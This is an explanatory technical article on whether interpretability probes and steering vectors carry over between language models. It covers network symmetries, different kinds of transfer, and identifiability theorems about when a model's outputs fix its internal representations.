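# Do probes and steering vectors transfer between neural networks?

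## What are probes and steering vectors, and what counts as transfer?

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a neural network computes while processing a text to predict a property of that text, such as whether it expresses a positive or negative opinion. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to those internal numbers while the network runs, to change its output. Both are common tools in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Researchers normally fit a probe or steering vector to one network, and the question of transfer is whether it is of any use in another.

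Whether probes and steering vectors transfer determines whether a finding about one model is evidence about any other. It also determines how much work a new model creates for the companies that now run probes on commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy probes in its Gemini models against misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. If probes do not transfer, every new model needs new probes, new labelled examples and another round of validation.

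### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (a few thousand in current models), and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so the vector at a given token after a given layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a given layer the hidden state, written h. Many probes use the hidden state at the last token, since that position can draw on the whole text before it.

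The last hidden state of all, the final representation f(x) for an input x, fixes the model's prediction of the next token. The output layer holds one vector g(y), the unembedding, for every token y in the vocabulary. Multiplying f(x) and g(y) coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products gives the logit of y, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

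Suppose the vocabulary held only "great", "fine" and "awful", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### Detecting sentiment with a probe

Sentiment makes a convenient example because one set of texts serves for both tools. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote short film reviews from a template ("I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it") and filled the two slots with either two positive words or two negative ones. They ran GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on these reviews and collected the hidden state at the adjective. One of their methods was a linear probe of the standard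 kind, logistic regression, which assigns each hidden state the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

that the review is positive. Training adjusts the vector w until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along w, the higher its score w·h and the more positive the probe's verdict.

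Researchers then score texts the probe was not trained on. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, and three models from different developers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their best sentiment probes reached AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.981 on held-out reviews, so in all three models, a single direction in the hidden state at a middle layer can distinguish positive from negative reviews with high accuracy.

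AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on separate validation data. If every score rose by the same amount in a new model, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would flag too many texts. Reusing a monitor therefore requires both a good AUROC after transfer and a threshold that suits the new model's scores.

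### Changing sentiment with a steering vector

The most common steering vector needs no training. It is the mean difference, v, which is the mean hidden state over the positive reviews minus the mean over the negative reviews. To steer, a researcher picks a layer and a strength a, and replaces the hidden state h at that layer with h + a·v as the model runs. Later layers then process the altered state. Tigges and colleagues gave a model an opening that began "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it" and added larger and larger negative multiples of a sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations grew steadily more negative without losing all coherence.

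To put a number on such an effect, Sadeghi and Becker took the first 24 words of a Yelp review, appended "Overall, the experience was", and measured how far steering moved the log-odds of positive against negative words as the next token. A hard enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, though, so a large effect on its own is weak evidence that a vector has anything to do with sentiment. They therefore also measured how much each vector changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Their yardstick was the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the next-token probabilities p without steering and q with it:

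KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ), where the sum runs over all tokens y.

The divergence is zero when p and q agree on every token, and it grows when q assigns little probability to tokens that are likely under p. Sadeghi and Becker compared all their vectors at strengths that produced the same small divergence on neutral text, so that no vector could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

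The probe's w and the mean difference v can point in nearly the same direction, but they don't always. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.991 between them, where 1 means the same direction. But when Sadeghi and Becker used the mean difference as a probe, for sentiment and for truthfulness, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.89, against 0.96 to 0.98 for the best direction. Hidden states vary for many reasons unrelated to sentiment, such as topic. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which that unrelated variation is large, while the mean difference doesn't account for it. For steering, however, the strongest directions were closer to the mean difference in every model. Evidence about probes is therefore not automatically evidence about steering vectors, or the reverse, since a probe might transfer to another model when a steering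 vector for the same concept does not.

### Why a coordinate of one model means nothing in another

The most obvious obstacle is that the two networks' vectors may have different numbers of coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026) note in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, have 2,048 coordinates, while those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096. The inner product of a 2,048-coordinate probe and a 4,096-coordinate state is undefined.

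Equal widths do not solve the problem. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the standard argument for a single hidden layer. The layer's output is a sum over neurons, Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, an offset bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the neurons does not change the function the network computes, as long as each neuron keeps its weights and offset.

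Suppose network A has a layer with two neurons. The first has the value 3 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and the second has the value 1 for both. The hidden states are (3, 1) and (0, 1), the mean difference is (3, 0), and the probe w = (1, 0) separates the classes perfectly. Network B is the same network with its two neurons swapped, so it gives the same output for every input, but its hidden states are (1, 3) and (1, 0). In B, A's probe gives every review a score of 1, so it performs at chance, and adding A's steering vector, (3, 0), changes only the neuron that doesn't vary with sentiment.

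In a transformer, this swap applies to neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, but most probes take the residual stream, which can be changed even more freely. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to rotate the residual stream by any orthogonal matrix O, which preserves lengths and angles, and adjust the surrounding weights so that the model's output does not change. This works because the only nonlinear step along the residual path is a normalisation that rescales the vector. Rotation does not affect the rescaling in RMSNorm, one common version, and models with LayerNorm, the other common version, can be rewritten to use RMSNorm. After the rotation, each hidden state h becomes Oh, so the old probe w must become Ow to give the same scores.

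In high dimensions, a random rotation leaves a vector nearly orthogonal to its original direction. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between the original and rotated vectors is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The training loss depends only on the outputs, so nothing in it makes two runs from different random starting weights settle on the same orientation. Such differences account for at least part of the distance between real models. After Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to align separately trained GPT-2 models, they could interpolate between the two sets of weights with little or no rise in loss.

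Bakker and Louizos moved probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have equal width and depth, and the probes performed at chance. The overall scale of hidden states also varies arbitrarily between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, a typical hidden state had a length of about 10 in Llama, about 40 in Qwen, and about 40,000 in Gemma. A steering vector of length 5 would be a large push in that Llama model, about half the length of a typical hidden state, but a negligible one in Gemma.

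### Three different claims called transfer

Writers use "transfer" for claims of very different strength. All involve a source model, on which someone fitted the probe or steering vector, and a target model, on which they want to use it.

Direct transfer means using the source model's vector unchanged in the target model. It works only if the two models share coordinates, at least along that vector's direction. It fails completely for networks A and B above.

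Mapped transfer means converting the vector before using it in the target model, with a map fitted between the two models' hidden states on the same texts. For A and B, the map only has to swap the two coordinates, which turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the converted vector works perfectly. Success shows that the two models arrange the concept in corresponding ways, apart from differences the map can undo. The strength of this evidence depends on the map. A map fitted using sentiment labels could learn where the target model represents sentiment, so that the source vector contributes little. Sadeghi and Becker guard against this by fitting linear maps on neutral text without concept labels.

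The weakest claim is that the method transfers. A researcher reruns the whole procedure on the target model, with labelled examples, and again finds a vector that works. This is refitting, which reuses only the procedure. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions this way in both GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of research models, and Sadeghi and Becker did so in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Such results support the idea that language models represent sentiment along a direction. They don't show whether the directions in different models correspond to each other, and refitting does not avoid the work of labelling.

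Refitting can succeed where a carried probe fails. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, partway through a model's solution to a maths problem, whether the answer would be correct. They made the models comparable by describing each hidden state by its similarity to a shared set of examples, which serves as a map between models. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, probes carried over from other models scored an AUROC of about 0.52. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so its hidden states did contain the information.

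### Which two models?

How much transfer to expect also depends on how the two models are related. The closest pair of separately trained models has the same architecture and training data but a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) treats a change of seed as the smallest possible change, and so as a guide to the most similarity to expect from pairs that differ in more ways. Even these pairs do not produce identical outputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked the KL divergence between such models during training and found that it fell sharply, rose again, and then slowly declined. The smaller models never converged again in that last phase, and models agreed less on rare words than on common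 ones. These differences in output matter for the theory of identifiability, which asks when a model's outputs determine its representation, because its simplest results assume two models with equal outputs.

A model and its updated version are a different case because the update starts from the original's weights. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset, or quantise it by storing its weights with fewer bits. Width, depth and layer numbering stay the same, and the coordinates start out identical, so direct transfer may work. A company that updates a model and leaves the old monitor running is using direct transfer by default. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests this practice by training probes on a base model, freezing them, and scoring them on quantised and fine-tuned versions.

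Two sizes in one family, such as the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, usually have similar training data but different widths and depths. When the widths differ, a probe or steering vector from one model can't be used on the other without some conversion. When the depths differ, researchers also have to decide which layer of the small model corresponds to which layer of the large one. Transfer between sizes could save money by letting a researcher develop a probe on the small model and use it on the large one.

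Models from different families can differ in training data, vocabulary, architecture and later fine-tuning all at once. For example, Sadeghi and Becker compared Llama and Qwen models with 32 layers each and a Gemma model with 48, so they took the hidden state at about 44 per cent of each model's depth. Successful transfer between families is the best evidence that a direction reflects something about language, or about learning from it, rather than the training history of one model.

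## When do a model's outputs determine its final representation?

Two models can assign the same probability to every possible next token after every text and still have different hidden states, for example when they have the same neurons in a different order. The final representation f(x) is more constrained, because only an inner product with the unembeddings and a softmax lie between it and the probabilities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that when two models have equal and sufficiently varied outputs, their final representations differ only by an invertible matrix. Such a matrix can rotate, stretch and shear the space, but it loses no information.

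### Why weights are not identifiable but functions can be

In statistics, a model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same probability distribution. In symbols, p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′, where θ is the full set of parameters. The mean and variance of a normal distribution are identifiable, since changing either changes the bell curve. With unlimited data, a statistician could recover both exactly.

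The weights of a neural network never have this property. One reason is the freedom to renumber neurons. Pacchiardi and Dutta (2022), in *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference*, point out another, which applies whenever a model's output depends on the inner product of two learned vectors. Multiply one vector by an invertible matrix A and the other by (Aᵀ)⁻¹, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, and the inner product stays the same:

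(A f) · ((Aᵀ)⁻¹ g) = f · g

Renumbering the neurons of an earlier layer doesn't change f(x), so it doesn't affect a probe on f(x). Roeder and colleagues therefore ask whether the outputs determine the functions f and g, and ignore which weights compute them. The matrix A does affect the probe, because it changes f(x). At most, the outputs can determine f up to such a matrix.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, defined this kind of partial determination in general terms. For a chosen notion of equivalence between models, a family of models is identifiable up to that equivalence if any two members with equal distributions are equivalent. The relevant relation here is linear equivalence, which holds between two models if one invertible matrix A gives f′(x) = A f(x) for every input x.

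The matrix A has to be the same for every input. For any single text, some invertible matrix turns one model's vector into the other's, as long as neither is zero, so allowing a different matrix for each text would impose no restriction. For a model with 768 coordinates, A has about 590,000 entries, which must fit every possible text.

### The softmax as an exponential family

The next-token formula can be shortened to p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)), where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every y". This is one case of a much older form, the conditional exponential family, which Pacchiardi and Dutta use to model simulations. With x as the input and y as the outcome, it is

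p(y | x) = h(y) exp(η(x)·t(y)) / Z(x).

Statisticians call η(x) the natural parameter and t(y) the sufficient statistic. The factor h(y) does not depend on the input, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts with average λ, has t(y) = y, η = log λ and h(y) = 1/y!. The normal distribution also has this form. *Exponential Family Attention* (Wibisono and Wang, 2025) treats the next word as a categorical variable, which is one choice from a fixed list, and uses other exponential families for quantities such as temperatures. In the categorical case with h(y) = 1, the natural parameter is f(x), the sufficient statistic is g(y), and the formula is the softmax.

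The theorem depends only on this form, so it also covers models that don't generate text. Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2 and GPT-3, the masked-word model BERT, ordinary image classifiers, and image models that learn by matching parts of the same picture. They exclude Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, because it applies a further nonlinear function to the inner product.

### Two models with the same outputs

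In a small example, two models each have three outputs, a, b and c, and a final representation with two coordinates. Model 1 has final representation f and unembeddings g. Model 2 has final representation A f and unembeddings (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g, where A is the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1).

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final representation of the input | (1, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Unembedding of a | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
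| Unembedding of b | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Unembedding of c | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Logit of a | 1·1 + 2·0 = 1 | 2·0.5 + 3·0 = 1 |
| Logit of b | 1·0 + 2·1 = 2 | 2·(−0.5) + 3·1 = 2 |
| Logit of c | 0 | 0 |

Both models give a, b and c probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The two models will also agree on any other input, as long as Model 2's representation is Model 1's multiplied by A. So we cannot tell from the outputs whether a model has the first set of vectors or the second. We still have to rule out more drastic differences, such as a third model that has the same outputs but whose final representation is a curved distortion of (1, 2) and its neighbours.

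### The theorem and its proof

Suppose two models have final representations f(x) and f′(x) with M coordinates each, and p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every input x and output y. Suppose also that in each model, the differences between unembeddings span the whole M-dimensional space. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every x.

The proof begins by comparing the probabilities of two outputs, y and c. Both have the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels when one divides them:

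p(y | x) / p(c | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / exp(f(x)·g(c)).

Taking logarithms leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(c)). The second model has the same probabilities and hence the same ratio, which gives

(g(y) − g(c))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(c))·f′(x).

This is one linear equation for the M unknown coordinates of f′(x). Keeping c as the reference and letting y run through M other outputs gives M such equations. Write L for the matrix whose columns are the M differences g(y) − g(c), and L′ for the same matrix in the second model. The equations then stack into

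Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

If L′ is invertible, both sides can be multiplied by the inverse of L′ᵀ:

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix A is therefore (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ. It is the same for every input x because it depends only on the unembeddings, which do not vary with x. It is invertible because L and L′ both are. This rules out the curved distortion, however flexible the networks that compute f and f′ are.

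In the example, M is 2, the reference output is c, and L is the identity matrix. L′ᵀ has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Its inverse, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), is the matrix that produced Model 2.

The outputs also constrain the unembeddings, but slightly less tightly. Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding raises all the logits for an input by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The outputs therefore constrain only the differences between unembeddings, and the differences in the two models are related by (Aᵀ)⁻¹. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) states the result in this form. Roeder and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that there is a matrix B with g′(y) = B g(y) for the unembeddings themselves. This is not true in general, because adding (5, 5) to all three unembeddings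 of Model 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged, but no matrix maps (0, 0) to (5, 5). This error does not affect the result for f.

### How many outputs are enough?

The inversion is the only step of the proof that can fail. It requires M linearly independent differences of unembeddings, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. A model with K outputs has K − 1 differences from the reference output, and every other difference is a combination of these. For instance, if c is the reference output, g(a) − g(b) equals (g(a) − g(c)) − (g(b) − g(c)). So K must be at least M + 1.

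Too few outputs can leave part of the representation undetermined. If we drop output b from the example, Model 1 has only one difference, g(a) − g(c) = (1, 0), so its probabilities depend only on the first coordinate of f(x). The second coordinate could be any function of the input, and could differ between models with identical outputs.

The outputs of a classifier with few classes usually don't determine its final representation. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences, so the theorem applies only if the final representation has nine coordinates or fewer. If it has 512, the probabilities constrain at most nine directions and leave at least 503 free. A probe that relies on those free directions has no guaranteed counterpart in another classifier, even one that outputs the same probabilities for every image.

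Language models have far more outputs than the proof requires. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and so requires at least 769 tokens, and Nielsen and colleagues note that its vocabulary has about 50,000. Having enough tokens does not guarantee that the differences are independent, but Roeder and colleagues argue that with random starting weights, exact dependence has probability zero. Trained unembeddings may still come close to dependence. The inverse in the proof then magnifies small discrepancies, which matters when the outputs are nearly but not exactly equal.

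Nielsen and colleagues also require the final representations to span the whole space. (They state this for differences from a reference input, which is slightly stronger.) When the condition includes both requirements, only one of the two models has to satisfy it. Take M inputs whose final representations in the first model are independent. Their log ratios for M suitable outputs form an invertible M × M matrix. The second model has the same log ratios, and it can produce an invertible matrix only if its own vectors span at least M dimensions.

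### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the two models' outputs to be exactly equal. The proof treats each input separately, so if two models agree only on English text, their representations are linearly related on English text but not necessarily on French text. Separately trained networks don't produce exactly equal outputs even on their training data, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between outputs does not guarantee similar representations. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any two training runs will produce models with equal outputs.

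The two models must also have equal width, because the proof inverts a square matrix. The theorem does not cover pairs of unequal width, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Finally, the result applies only to f(x). An earlier hidden state passes through more nonlinear layers before the output, so the proof has no equation like the one above to start from. This seriously limits the result's practical use, since researchers usually fit probes and steering vectors at middle layers.

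### Origins in independent component analysis

The argument comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering separate signals from mixtures of them. In a standard example, several people talk in a room with several microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. If the mixing is linear, ICA can usually recover the voices, though not their order or original volume. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovery from nonlinear mixing is impossible without further information.

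Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues use variational autoencoders, networks that generate data from a small set of hidden variables, to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the hidden variables are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. Rotating them does not change their joint distribution, and the network can undo the rotation in its first step. The rotated model fits the data equally well, so no amount of data can show which set of hidden variables is right.

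The remedy is an additional observed variable, such as a class label or a time index, that changes the distribution of the hidden variables. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved that a model with n hidden variables, each with k sufficient statistics, can then recover these statistics up to an invertible matrix and a fixed offset. One condition is that the extra variable takes at least nk + 1 values whose natural parameters have linearly independent differences. This count matches the M + 1 outputs because both proofs require a square, invertible matrix of differences. In a simulation with five hidden variables and 40 time segments, the variables their method recovered had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three autoencoders that ignored the segment labels failed.

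Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, studied a model closer to the softmax. It gives an observation x the density exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y), where y is a label or other side information and f and g are neural networks. Their theorem requires f to be differentiable and its derivatives to satisfy a further condition. They verified the conditions for fully connected networks with one type of activation function and restricted layer widths, an architecture that Pacchiardi and Dutta call "quite restrictive".

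Roeder and colleagues' proof uses no derivatives, so their softmax theorem holds for discrete inputs such as text. The 2019 paper on autoencoders originally claimed to cover discrete data too, but withdrew the claim because of an error in its proof. The softmax theorem does not depend on that proof.

The softmax theorem is also more limited than ICA, which is used to recover the variables that generated the data, such as the individual voices. The theorem only compares two models with each other, so they can be linearly equivalent even if both have learned the same misleading pattern.

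### What equal outputs imply for single neurons

*ICE-BeeM* distinguishes two degrees of identifiability. Interpretability researchers have since adopted the distinction, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), on methods for finding known concepts in language models, lists both degrees. Under weak identifiability, equal distributions imply f′(x) = A f(x) + c, where A is a matrix and c a fixed vector. Under strong identifiability, each coordinate of one model's representation equals a single coordinate of the other's, up to scale and offset, so the neurons match one to one after reordering.

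The theorem for the softmax establishes weak identifiability. (The offset c appears if the output layer adds a constant to each logit, as in many classifiers.) Under weak identifiability, anything that a linear probe can read from f(x), another linear probe can read from A f(x). Weak identifiability implies very little about individual neurons, because each coordinate of f′(x) can be a mixture of all the coordinates of f(x).

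The example pair shows this. The second neuron of Model 2 is the sum of both neurons of Model 1. Suppose another input is represented as (3, 1) in Model 1 and (6, 4) in Model 2, so that both models give it logits of 3, 1 and 0. The second neuron is more active on the first input in Model 1 (2 against 1), but more active on the new input in Model 2 (4 against 3). A researcher who named this neuron after the texts that activate it most could reach opposite conclusions in two models with identical behaviour. The angle between the unembeddings of a and b also differs, from 90 degrees in Model 1 to about 117 degrees in Model 2.

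Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues had to change the model to get strong identifiability. One change restricts f(x) to non-negative values and assumes that it can take every combination of them. Equal models must then be related by a matrix that maps the non-negative region exactly onto itself, and only matrices that reorder and rescale the axes do that. The matrix in the example does not, because it sends (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to itself, so no non-negative input reaches (1, 0). The other change appends the square of each coordinate to f(x), which doubles the number of features and requires 2M + 1 values of y instead of M + 1.

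They trained such models from 20 random starting points on each of three image datasets. The representations agreed more closely across runs than those of a baseline without labels, both after fitting a linear map and in direct comparisons of individual coordinates. An ordinary softmax output layer has neither modification and allows every invertible A, so equal outputs alone give no reason to expect neurons in the final representation to match.

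### The experiments of 2020

Real networks are trained on finite data and rarely reach the best possible fit, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close such networks come to linear equivalence. Their models are small or old by current standards, and the experiments are mainly of historical interest as the first check of the theorem.

They used the mean canonical correlation, or mean CCA. Given two models' representations of the same inputs, canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of coordinates in each model that correlates most strongly with the other. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

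The researchers ran a simulation in which the theorem's assumptions could hold. They drew points in the plane from a normal distribution, divided them radially into 18 classes, and trained a small network with a two-coordinate final representation (M = 2) on these labels. Three classes would have met the theorem's minimum for a representation of this size. They then replaced the labels with the network's own predictions, so that another network of the same design could fit them perfectly. Two new networks, trained on these predictions from different random weights, reached linear alignment after about 4,000 steps, apart from small optimisation errors. So on an easy problem, ordinary training can bring two networks' outputs close enough to equal for the theorem's conclusion to hold approximately.

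The image experiment was less controlled. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each network received a patch from the top half of a picture and had to pick out the matching bottom patch from a batch of 256. The final representation had 64 coordinates. Mean CCA between independently trained networks rose during training, with more training images, and as the hidden layers were widened from 64 to 8,192 units. The researchers compared five pairs of networks at each setting. One would expect this pattern if better-fitted networks approach the same distribution, but the researchers did not measure how far apart the outputs were.

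For text, they trained a word-prediction model twice with only two coordinates so they could plot the results. After a linear map fitted by regression, the two sets of word vectors nearly coincided. They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. They ran all four on about 2,000 sentences and measured how strongly the models' final representations correlated, and did the same for the hidden states at three earlier layers, averaging over all pairs of models. To limit chance correlations from noisy directions, they first reduced each representation to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variance. The final representations correlated much more strongly between models than the earlier layers did.

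Roeder and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but the theorem does not apply to any of these pairs, since the four models have different widths and different outputs. The last layer might be the most similar only because it is closest to the training objective, which all four models share. The comparison also uses only 16 directions, which leaves out 752 of the smallest model's 768 dimensions, whereas linear equivalence is a claim about all of them.

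## Do outputs determine the middle layers?

Equal outputs guarantee much less about the middle layers than Roeder and colleagues' theorem guarantees about the final representation. Write the network as G(F(x)), where F computes the hidden state h at some middle layer and G is everything after it. Now apply any invertible function T to the hidden state and undo it at the start of the next layer:

G(T⁻¹(T(F(x)))) = G(F(x)).

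The new network has the hidden state T(h) where the old one had h, and it gives the same output for every text. By the theorem, T must be a matrix at the last layer, but it can also be nonlinear at a middle layer because the layers after it are nonlinear.

After a nonlinear T, even a linear probe refitted with new labels may not be perfectly accurate. Suppose a hidden state (a, b) has a = 1 for positive reviews and a = −1 for negative ones, while b is −2, 0 or 2 depending on the film's genre. The probe (1, 0) separates the reviews perfectly. Let T turn (a, b) into (a + b², b), which the next layer can undo by subtracting b². The positive reviews are now at (5, −2), (1, 0) and (5, 2), and the negative ones at (3, −2), (−1, 0) and (3, 2). The point (3, 0) is midway between the negative reviews at (3, −2) and (3, 2), and it is also a weighted average of the positive ones, so no straight line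 separates the positive reviews from the negative ones.

Steering has the same problem. In the original network, adding (0, 2) moves any review to the next genre. In the new network, the same move requires adding (−4, 2) for reviews with b = −2 and (4, 2) for reviews with b = 0, so no single steering vector works for all reviews.

### The rotation symmetry of transformers

A real layer has a fixed form, so it can't undo every T. Transformers with RMSNorm can exactly undo a rotation of the residual stream, one of the symmetries that Theus and colleagues used to align GPT-2 models. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos and colleagues, 2024) uses this symmetry to shrink language models. It rotates the residual stream so that the directions of greatest variance line up with the coordinate axes, then deletes the coordinates that vary least.

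RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation O leaves unchanged. (It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, but one can move these factors into the next weight matrix.) To rotate the whole residual stream without changing the output:

1. Multiply every token's starting vector by O.
2. Replace the matrix W through which each block takes its input with WOᵀ. Since OᵀO is the identity, the block's internal values stay the same.
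3. Multiply each block's output matrix by O, so that what it adds to the stream has the new orientation.
4. Multiply every unembedding by O, which leaves the logits unchanged because (Og)·(Of) = g·f.

A general invertible matrix would not work, because it stretches some directions more than others and the normalisation would then divide by the wrong number. Making every vector added to the stream 100 times longer does work, because normalisation removes the factor before any block uses it (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). This freedom to rescale may help explain why Sadeghi and Becker found hidden states of such different lengths in their three models.

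The same rotation has to apply at every layer, because each block adds its output to the residual stream. *SliceGPT* uses a different rotation for each block, but it has to insert extra matrices into the connections between blocks to do so. So if two ordinary transformers differed only by this symmetry, a rotation fitted between their final representations would also convert a probe from any middle layer, up to scale. Separately trained models differ in other ways too, so the similarity of their middle layers has to be measured.

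### Identifiability with a tolerance

We can always write down an alternative network with T inserted, but training may never produce it. The architecture limits what each layer can compute, and common training methods favour some solutions over others. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that makes part of this argument precise for layers before the last.

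Statistical and structural identifiability are different properties, though earlier work often treated them as one. A model is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same representation, up to a simple class of transformations such as rotations. It is structurally identifiable if the representation also matches some real factor behind the data, such as the position of an object in a picture. For example, everyone who fits a straight line to a curved relationship gets the same line, given enough data. The line is statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable, because it does not recover the curve. Transfer between models requires only statistical identifiability.

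Trained networks never agree exactly, so Nelson and colleagues build a tolerance ε into both definitions. Let r(x) and r′(x) be the representations from any two sets of weights that minimise the expected loss. The model is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to a class of transformations if some transformation t in that class satisfies

‖r(x) − t(r′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for every input x, except for a set of inputs with probability zero. For the structural version, one compares r with the true factor u(x) and requires ‖t(r(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε. With ε = 0, the statistical definition covers Roeder and colleagues' result. Both definitions concern the worst case, so one badly matched text is enough to exceed the tolerance.

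The theorem supposes that two optimal networks have the same outputs, G(h) = G′(h′). It also requires the later layers, G and G′, to be smooth and invertible, and to stretch or shrink the distance between nearby hidden states by at most a factor of 1 + L. Finally, the hidden states must fill a convex region, one without holes or dents. The two networks' hidden states then differ only by a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error of at most

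ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two hidden states and c depends only on the number of coordinates. To prove this, the researchers go from one network's hidden state to the other's by way of the shared output, h′ = G′⁻¹(G(h)). Each of the two steps changes distances by at most 1 + L, so the whole trip changes them by at most (1 + L)². An older geometric theorem shows that a map which nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, and such maps are rigid motions. The curved T from the film example is therefore ruled out if both networks' later layers come close enough to preserving distances.

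However, the bound is very loose. Nelson and colleagues put c at about 18.8 for three coordinates. If the later layers change distances by at most 10 per cent (L = 0.1), the permitted error is 8.6 times the largest distance between any two hidden states, which is no restriction. The error falls below that distance only if L is less than about 0.0014. c does not get smaller with more coordinates, and language models have thousands. So the theorem gives a reason to expect training that preserves distances to make representations more consistent, but it does not give a useful bound on the error for a language model.

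Its extension to language models also seems to have a gap. The proof requires the two networks to agree exactly where G ends, but for language models, Nelson and colleagues end G at the final representation, which the outputs determine only up to an invertible matrix. Such a matrix can stretch distances by any amount, and the bound has no term for this stretching.

To support the claim that real networks come near the condition on distances, the researchers cite work showing that weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) and residual connections push a network towards it. They acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test. Their most direct experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on images of handwritten digits. The middle layer had two coordinates. The researchers controlled how much the later layers distorted distances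 by making the activation function more or less linear. They trained ten pairs of networks at each of six settings and discarded 11 of the 60 pairs because of poor reconstruction. In the rest, the mismatch between the two middle layers after the best rigid motion shrank towards zero as the distortion did.

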